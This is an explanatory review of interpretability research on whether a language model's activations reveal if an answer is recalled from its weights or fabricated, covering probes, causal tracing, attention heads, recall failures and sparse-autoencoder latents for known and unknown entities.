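# Can a language model's internals show how much of its output is recalled and how much is made up?

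## What counts as retrieved knowledge, and what as fabrication?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting which piece comes next. To train it, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts well. The weights come to hold a great many facts, which researchers call stored knowledge or parametric knowledge. An answer counts as recall when the model produces it by drawing on stored knowledge about its subject. A model can also answer when its weights hold nothing relevant, and a specific claim it makes this way is a fabrication, even if it happens to be true. The more common term, hallucination, means a fluent false output of any cause, so it excludes fabrications that happen to be true and includes false outputs that aren't fabrications.

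The wording of an answer gives little help in telling whether a model recalled it or made it up. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and that 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers that a model computes while it answers. If recall and fabrication involve different computations, those numbers may show which of the two took place, and perhaps how much of each a text contains.

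### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

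Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel to which every layer adds its output:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it can carry information about Obama from earlier layers to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, and much of the retrieval of facts seems to happen there. Researchers call the intermediate numbers in these computations activations, and the vector at one layer and position a hidden state. The model computes new activations for every text, using weights that stay fixed after training.

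After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every entry in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this gives each token a score, called a logit, and how the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure cannot return an empty result. After "The population of the village is", softmax must still spread all the probability over the vocabulary, and numbers will get most of it whether or not the weights hold the figure. The model can answer "I don't know" only if it has learned to produce those tokens in such a context.

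### Probes, and what their scores leave open

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the coming answer will be correct, from a model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fitted weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Kazei took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and compressed its 2,048 numbers to 16. He then fitted the probe on four fifths of the questions at a time and tested it on the rest. Success on the held-out questions means that the hidden state contains information about the property, but as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information.

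Studies mostly grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A fabrication detector should instead score fabricated claims higher. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging words reached an AUROC of only 0.56.

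AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUROC can still give the wrong share of fabricated claims. For example, if a detector gives five claims the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the top two are fabrications, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. Flagging every claim above 0.5 gives the correct share, 40%. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 1, but no claim passes 0.5 and the reported share falls to 0%. Taking square roots of the original scores also preserves the AUROC, but four claims pass and the share rises to 80%. AUROC also doesn't measure how common fabrication is, because it compares one fabricated claim with one that isn't. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.9 both on a text with 5% fabrication and on one with 50%.

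Real detectors can rank answers well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the method with the second-highest AUROC gave some of the least accurate probabilities, and another method put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 regardless of the true label. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports "flag-rate bias" alongside AUROC, which is the share of answers flagged minus the share that should be flagged. Correcting a measured share for such errors is a separate statistical problem.

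### Support and truth are separate questions

Many studies label answers as right or wrong and then treat those labels as a measure of what the model knows. This merges the question of whether the output is based on something the model learned about the subject with the question of whether the output is true. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four combinations.

| | True | False |
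|---|---|---|
| **Rests on what the model learned about the subject** | Canberra as the capital of Australia | Sydney as the capital of Australia |
| **Does not** | An obscure player's nationality, guessed rightly from the name | An invented population for an obscure village |

Canberra and the village cause no difficulty. The other two cells are where an estimate can go wrong.

Sydney is a false answer with a real basis in the weights, because texts about Australia constantly mention its largest city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the link between Barack Obama and Chicago. This link can lead a model to the true statement that Obama studied in Chicago and, possibly by much the same route, to the false one that he was born there. The paper calls such an error an associated hallucination, and one that hardly depends on the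 subject an unassociated hallucination. An associated hallucination is neither recall of a fact nor a fabrication in the sense used here, so anyone who divides outputs into "recalled" and "made up" has to decide where it belongs.

The guessed nationality is the reverse case, and it may be common. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model can say Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has stored the fact or because her name sounds Swedish. They re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. For 510 of them, the model had probably relied on a surface cue, such as the form of a name, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for memorisation to be likely. If those estimates are roughly right, counting every correct answer as recall greatly overstates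 how much the model recalls, at least for a model as old and small as GPT-2 XL.

Philosophers have long refused to count a lucky guess as knowledge, but they disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) examines five definitions. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs. Robert Nozick holds that a guess lacks justification. The definitions require very different things of a language model. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a rewording with Hamburg. It passes a test that requires only one correct completion, but fails one that requires consistency. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions preferred different definitions. The line between the rows of the table is therefore partly a matter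 of choice, and support probably comes in degrees.

Kazei points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates correctness from support, although support there means evidence in the model's context, not facts in its weights. Each prompt lacked a value that the model needed, and the experimenters prepared two versions of the missing value, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. Of 64 cases, 21 ended in an unsupported answer, ten of them wrong and eleven right by accident. The model saw the same text under both versions, so no reading of its activations could have distinguished the accidentally right answers from the wrong ones. Internal signals can therefore in principle reveal whether an answer is supported, but they can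 reveal whether it is true only to the extent that truth correlates with support.

### Three quantities under one name

The ratio of recalled to invented material could mean any of three quantities, and a figure for one cannot be converted into a figure for another.

The *text share* is the proportion of claims in a single text that the model fabricated. If a generated biography makes 20 claims and six have no support, the text share is 30%. Calculating it requires first defining a claim, since "born in Lyon in 1931" could be one or two. The claims also depend on one another because the model generates each token from the earlier ones, so an invented birthplace can lead it to invent a school.

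The *answer share* is the proportion of fabricated answers over many questions. Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual queries and sorted its answers into 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. If only correct answers count as recalled, the model recalled 28.5% of its answers. If associated hallucinations also count as drawing on the weights, the figure rises to 40%. The answer share depends heavily on the questions as well as the model. Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of the answers were unassociated hallucinations, compared with 34% among the most popular.

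The *token share* is the part of a single token's support that comes from recall about the subject. The idea makes sense because the residual stream is a sum, which, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes, lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of individual components. Suppose the token "Canberra" has a logit of 8. Components that carry information about Australia contribute 6, the rest of the prompt contributes 3, and some other component contributes −1. Recall then supplies 75% of the total, or 67% of the positive contributions. Neither figure means much on its own, because adding the same amount to every token's logit changes both percentages but none of the probabilities. A researcher has to pick a rival token, such as "Sydney", and decompose the difference between the two logits.

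Another way to estimate the token share is attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information from some tokens to later ones. If blocking "Australia" cuts the probability of "Canberra" from 0.8 to 0.2, three quarters of that probability depended on the blocked route. But Barez and colleagues warn that transformers often carry the same information along several routes, so one intervention can miss part of the mechanism.

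### The missing answer key

Measuring any of the three quantities requires examples with trustworthy labels. An encyclopedia can often provide them for truth, but no comparable source exists for support. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that there is "no true oracle" for what a model has stored. The ideal test would train a second model from scratch on a corpus that provably leaves out the topic, but hardly anyone can afford to do that for every topic.

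Two studies give a rough estimate of how often models answer correctly without having stored the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on small models trained on anonymised text. Without a supporting passage, they correctly answered between 0.4% and 3.9% of the questions in two standard sets, compared with 11% to 40% for ordinary models of the same sizes. The rate is much higher in multiple-choice tests. In *LUMOS* (2026), Ye, Kim and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, about events after the models' release. The largest model chose the right option up to 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ye and colleagues had already removed every question that any of three model sizes answered correctly even once in eleven open-ended attempts, so most of the excess over chance probably comes from implausible wrong options.

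*LUMOS* also shows that exposure is not the same as knowledge. The smallest model correctly answered 54% of the multiple-choice questions about entities that occur exactly once in the training data, and the largest answered 68% correctly. The count of occurrences relies on exact string matching, so it misses facts that the corpus states in other words.

Few models come with public training data, so most researchers rely on behavioural tests. *HACK* (2025) studies only questions for which all six of a model's answers are correct or none are. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, treat a film or a player as known if the model gets at least two attributes right and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong. They concede that some of the right answers may be guesses and that a model may know an entity but miss the attributes they chose. Both papers also leave out the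 cases in between, which makes the two classes easier to separate than they would be in ordinary use.

A model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) finds that ordinary text generation understates what models have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers with wrong ones and define knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. In 9% of their questions, a probe on the hidden states ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Their definition is better than judging knowledge by a single answer, but it cannot settle what probes detect, because a probe does the scoring.

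Using invented entities leaves little doubt that the model is ignorant of them, so the labels are about as reliable as they can be. Peleg and colleagues used fictitious authors from a benchmark as the unknown class and Harry Potter as the known one, and a classifier on their geometric measures separated the two perfectly. But Harry Potter is one of the most discussed subjects in print and nobody has written about the invented authors, so a signal for fame would separate them as well as a signal for recall. Models also don't always guess blindly about invented people. Saynova and colleagues collected thousands of confident predictions about synthetic people, which the models had based on cues in the names or the prompts.

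Entities newer than the training data are real, and the model should have no facts about them. Kazei's test of Qwen3-1.7B shows that the cutoff separates known from unknown facts imperfectly. The model correctly answered 19.5% of the questions about events after its cutoff, and failed about 67% of those on obscure earlier facts that its training data probably contained. Nearly every question about later events also named a year, and features of the question text alone were enough to distinguish the two periods with about 95% accuracy. A probe trained on such questions may therefore detect the date rather than whether the model knows the answer. Ferrando and colleagues checked their results on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, but acknowledge that some of the titles may have been in the training data anyway.

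Causal interventions try to test directly whether stored knowledge supports an answer. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called the error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average among correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. They counted every correct answer as recall without applying this test, although some correct answers must have shifted less than that average and some may have been lucky guesses. The intervention also removes the name itself along with whatever the model has stored about the person. Saynova and colleagues mention a model that predicts Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because of the form of the name. Blocking those tokens would probably change the prediction a lot, even if the weights held no fact about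 any such person.

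## How does a model recall a fact, and how does recall fail?

Blocking a name's tokens shows that an answer depends on the name, but not how the model gets from the name to the answer. Most of what researchers know about that process comes from short prompts in which a subject and a relation determine one attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple.

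### From a name to an attribute

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most when GPT-2 XL completes such a prompt. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". The third run repeats the noisy one but replaces a single hidden state with its saved version from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information needed for the answer.

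Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. They then rewrote the weights of a single MLP so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris, and found that such edits still worked when the prompt was reworded. But a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that later researchers changed facts by editing other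 parts of the network.

Geva and colleagues followed the information from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They describe three steps.

1. **Enrichment.** The early layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. **Transfer of the relation.** Attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt, where the model will predict the next token.
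3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention at the last position draws the requested attribute out of the enriched subject.

To measure enrichment, they converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the output of the final layer. They then calculated the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

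The evidence for the transfer came from attention knockout, in which the researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens. Blocking the subject's tokens over a window of middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position first and to act as a query on the subject.

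The researchers tested extraction by checking whether the output of any single attention layer at the last position already ranked the model's final answer first. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 68.2% of the prompts, and the MLPs did the same for 31.3%. The attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention must select it from among many others. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the attention layers were given an early version of the subject's hidden state, they extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

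The three-step account is well supported for the prompts that Geva and colleagues studied, but they kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results can't show whether models produce false answers differently. The prompts for GPT-2 XL also appear to be the set that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined, so some of what was counted as recall may have been guessing from a name. The components involved in recall also vary across models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play the key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

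### Several contributions to one score

An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, each moving its own information. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used 106 prompts to examine what individual heads in the model Pythia-2.8b contribute to the final answer. They calculated how much each head adds to each token's logit, and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

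Some attention heads draw almost entirely on the subject and add its attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, by similar amounts regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both. The MLPs at the last position mostly raise the score of any answer of the right kind. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject contributes "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation contributes "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" ranks first because it receives both contributions, even if neither alone would have put it there.

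A single word can therefore be part recall and part guess. The relation contributes roughly the same thing for any building, including one that doesn't exist.

An invented example shows how hard it is to state the two parts as a ratio and say how much of an answer is recall. Suppose a prompt asks for a person's nationality, and the only possible answers are Norwegian and Danish. A generic pathway, which ignores the name, gives Norwegian a score of 3.0 and Danish 2.5. A pathway specific to the name adds 4.0 to Norwegian and 0.5 to Danish. The totals are 7.0 and 3.0, so the model answers "Norwegian".

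| Scale (invented example) | Generic pathway alone | Both pathways | Recall's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Norwegian" | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 / 7.0 = 57% |
| Lead over "Danish" | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 / 4.0 = 87.5% |
| Probability of "Norwegian" | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.98 = about 37% |

All three calculations are correct. On the probability scale, the result also depends on which pathway the researcher removes. Removing the name-specific pathway reduces the probability by 37%, but removing the generic one reduces it by only about 1%, because the name-specific pathway alone would give 0.97. The two losses don't add up to 100% because softmax doesn't preserve sums. A researcher must therefore choose a rival answer, a scale and an order of removal before a ratio within one token means anything. If the name were unknown and its pathway added nothing, the model would still favour "Norwegian" with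 a probability of 0.62, and a reader would see the same word.

Measurements on the real model raise the same problem. Chughtai and colleagues subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary from the logit of the right answer, then divided the difference among the model's components. Subject heads supplied 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Recall's share is 18% if only subject heads count as recall, and up to 45% if mixed heads count in full. The calculation also leaves out several components that lowered the difference.

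Removing each group's direct contribution ranked the groups differently, and the ranking changed with the type of question. The measure of damage was the loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. On prompts about athletes' sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 17% and removing the MLPs raised it by 483%. On prompts about the main nutrient in a food, removing the subject heads raised it by 191%, while removing the relation heads raised it by only 11%.

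Generic and specific contributions are also harder to separate in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that drew only on the relation's tokens still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier layers had already copied facts about the player onto the word "sport". When they blocked that route, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Classifying the head's contribution by the tokens it drew on would have counted recalled information as generic.

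### Stored facts that don't reach the output

The additive picture suggests that recall can fail when the generic pathway outweighs the name-specific one. Suppose the generic pathway in the invented example had added 7.0 to the score for "Danish" instead of 2.5. "Danish" would then have scored 7.5 and "Norwegian" 7.0. The model would have answered "Danish" even though its weights held the right answer and the name-specific pathway still scored "Norwegian" 3.5 higher.

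Gekhman and colleagues describe a real case that may be similar. They asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Yet a probe on the model's hidden states ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. This ranking is the evidence that the model knew the answer. The probe scored the correct answers only 0.465 and 0.080, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected both.

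Their full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the probe with scores that need no access to hidden states, including the probability of generating an answer and the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. The probe ranked answers better for every model on every type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so how much knowledge is hidden depends heavily on the model.

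Much of this knowledge is hard to bring out by sampling. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to select from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer by hand wherever the samples lacked it raised accuracy further, to 32.0%.

Hidden knowledge makes fabrication harder to detect. A signal that the model has stored the manufacturer of the Volvo B58 would not show that its answer came from that fact. A detector could correctly find that the weights hold the right answer and still mislead us about whether they support the answer the model gave.

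Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same kind of failure in larger commercial models, whose hidden states they couldn't read. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of eight attempts.

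GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall 26% to 34% of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing part of the remaining errors.

The gap between encoded and known facts comes partly from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. The passage may also help the model infer an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

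However, the definitions can't explain why some facts are harder to recall than others. Rarity seems to impair access much more than storage, at least for facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

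Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may recall where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the three-step mechanism partly explains this, because training on "A is B" strengthens a route that starts from A and extracts B, but not a route from B to A.

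The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice tests, and Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions. But the name "Oasis" appears among the options, so the model could start from that name, extract the Boardwalk and match it to the question, using only the original direction.

When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, which developers call thinking, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference is good evidence that many failures occur because the model can't access a fact it has encoded, since reasoning can't easily supply an isolated fact that the weights lack. Even with thinking, the strongest models still couldn't recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

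Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained a related result in *From Storage to Access*. They trained a model to write down missing connecting facts, then gave those facts to an answering model they had not trained. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%.

### Failure at the first token

A wrong first token can commit a model to a wrong answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by starting the response with the right answer's first token and letting the model continue. They used 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and excluded single-token answers. Giving the right first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy, and so did a plausible but wrong one in the models where they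 tried it.

The cue gives away part of the answer, so a model could use it to guess. For example, a model asked to name the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris if told that the name starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore tested each question with two cues in turn, the first token of its own answer and the first token of the answer to another question with the same type of answer. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model assigned them, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely first tokens.

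Both cues usually changed the model's answer, so a change alone is little evidence that the model knew the fact. But the model continued the right start with more confidence than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of the questions, which is clearly but modestly above the 50% expected by chance. If a model always preferred the right start when it had stored the fact, and otherwise chose at random, these figures would mean that it had stored the fact in only a fifth to a third of the cases. So some of the errors that a cue corrects are failures of recall, and others are probably informed guesses.

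Sampling the model's reasoning several times without the cue gives a second estimate. In 16 attempts with reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This supports the view that the cue often helps the model recall something already stored in its weights, though the test is lenient because one right answer in 16 could be a lucky guess.

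Recall failures also vary in degree. When the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, the cue fixed about two thirds of the errors, but it fixed less than a third when that token ranked below the top thousand. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) similarly reports that when models tuned to follow instructions answered wrongly, the right answer had received a non-trivial probability in a substantial fraction of cases, and that this fraction grew with model size. The study links these failures to how a model spreads probability across different wordings of the same answer. For instance, "New York City" and "NYC" might together be more probable than "Chicago", even though each is less probable than "Chicago" on its own.

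### Knowing the facts but choosing wrongly

A model can also fail when it has to use two facts together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a biography that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to pick the other. They also asked about the relevant fact for each scientist separately. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

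| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices with both facts answered correctly | Wrong choices with both facts answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0.0% |
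| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

The first column of figures gives the share of all questions, and the other two give shares of the wrong choices. In 36% to 80% of its errors, a model got both relevant facts right when asked about them one at a time. Missing knowledge still contributes to errors. In most of the remaining errors the model got exactly one of the two facts wrong, which may have misled it, and every model erred much more often when it didn't know both. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.

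Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations that override the decisive fact. In their example, a model is given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The description fits Enrico Fermi, but the mention of relativity can lead the model to choose Albert Einstein. Such an error would resemble the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe, because it rests on something the model learned. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the results.

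When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and to at most 3.4% in the other two. The models could therefore compare the candidates when given the facts. Because Hu and colleagues observed only the models' answers, they couldn't determine whether the decisive fact was absent from the activations or was present but overridden by a stronger association.

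## Does a model register whether it recognises a name?

Researchers who can read a model's activations have mostly begun by asking whether the model has stored anything at all about the subject, a coarser question than whether it has stored one decisive fact. Ferrando and colleagues found activations that track the answer to this coarser question in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a tool that splits a hidden state into parts that people can often interpret.

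### Latents for known and unknown names

A hidden state is hard to read number by number, because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and each latent has a fixed direction among the model's activations. Multiplying each direction by its latent's value and adding the results approximately restores the original:

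hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Here a₁ is the value of the first latent and d₁ is its direction. The autoencoder sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for every latent that fires (has a value above zero), so the autoencoder learns to represent each hidden state with only a few directions. Many latents end up firing on one recognisable kind of text. Training uses no labels, so a name such as "unknown-entity latent" is researchers' interpretation of when the latent fires.

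Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They had the models complete sentences about these entities, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right, and dropped the rest. They then recorded which latents fired at the last token of the name, where, according to Geva and colleagues, the subject's attributes accumulate.

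The researchers ranked the latents by a separation score. For unknown entities, this is the share of unknown entities on which a latent fires minus the share of known ones. For known entities, the subtraction is reversed. If a latent fired on 70% of the unknown films and 10% of the known ones, it would score 60 points for films. Each latent has four such scores, one per type of entity, and was ranked by its lowest, so a latent that worked only for songs could not come first. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

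In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then stayed level. The latents that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers. This is consistent with a model that registers a subject as known once it has begun to retrieve the subject's attributes, but also with a simpler process that recognises the name without retrieving anything.

The top known-entity latent fired on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top unknown-entity latent fired on the altered versions "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A human reader would take "Michael Joordan" for a typing error, and the misspelling doesn't change how many facts about the player the weights hold. The unknown-entity latent therefore seems to respond at least partly to the form of the name.

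On the 283 songs newer than the models' cutoff, the top latents fired at the following rates.

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference has the expected sign in all three models, but the latents are far from reliable on individual titles. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent fired on more than a fifth of them. Many new songs have the same titles as older ones, which may account for some of these cases.

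Ferrando and colleagues also concluded that the latents can't be explained by how predictable a token is alone. Predictability was a possible explanation because the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. In a large sample of web text, however, the correlations between the latents' values and the probability the model had given each token ranged from 0 to 0.067.

This test is weaker than it looks because the latents fire rarely. Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The evidence that a latent doesn't just track predictability is stronger for the unknown-entity latent, whose correlation was zero, although the researchers found that it tends to fire on somewhat less predictable tokens.

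### Steering a model into refusal

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers switched from the base model, which only continues text, to the chat version of Gemma 2, which its developers had also trained to decline some questions. They steered it by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream:

new state = old state + α × direction

Researchers steered the models at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the question. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some of them. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Gemma 2 9B and Llama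 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects, except that the known-entity latent did not reduce Llama's refusals.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse such questions. The steering results therefore suggest that chat training taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to refuse.

The researchers used a large α, between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector. If the two vectors are at right angles, the added one makes up 80% of the squared length of the result. The responses changed erratically as α increased. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With α at 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, within the chosen range, it described him as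 a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled sentence about a "Leo Barnhart" and baseball.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers edited Gemma 2 2B's weights so that no component could write along the direction of the unknown-entity latent, and refusals fell sharply. Ordinary refusals therefore appear to depend on something the model writes in this direction, though not necessarily on the latent's value at the name alone.

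The latents also affect the attention heads that extract attributes. In Gemma 2 2B, two such heads promote words like "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both heads attend more to the names of known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. These changes appeared at a much lower steering strength, with α at 100 in the Gemma models.

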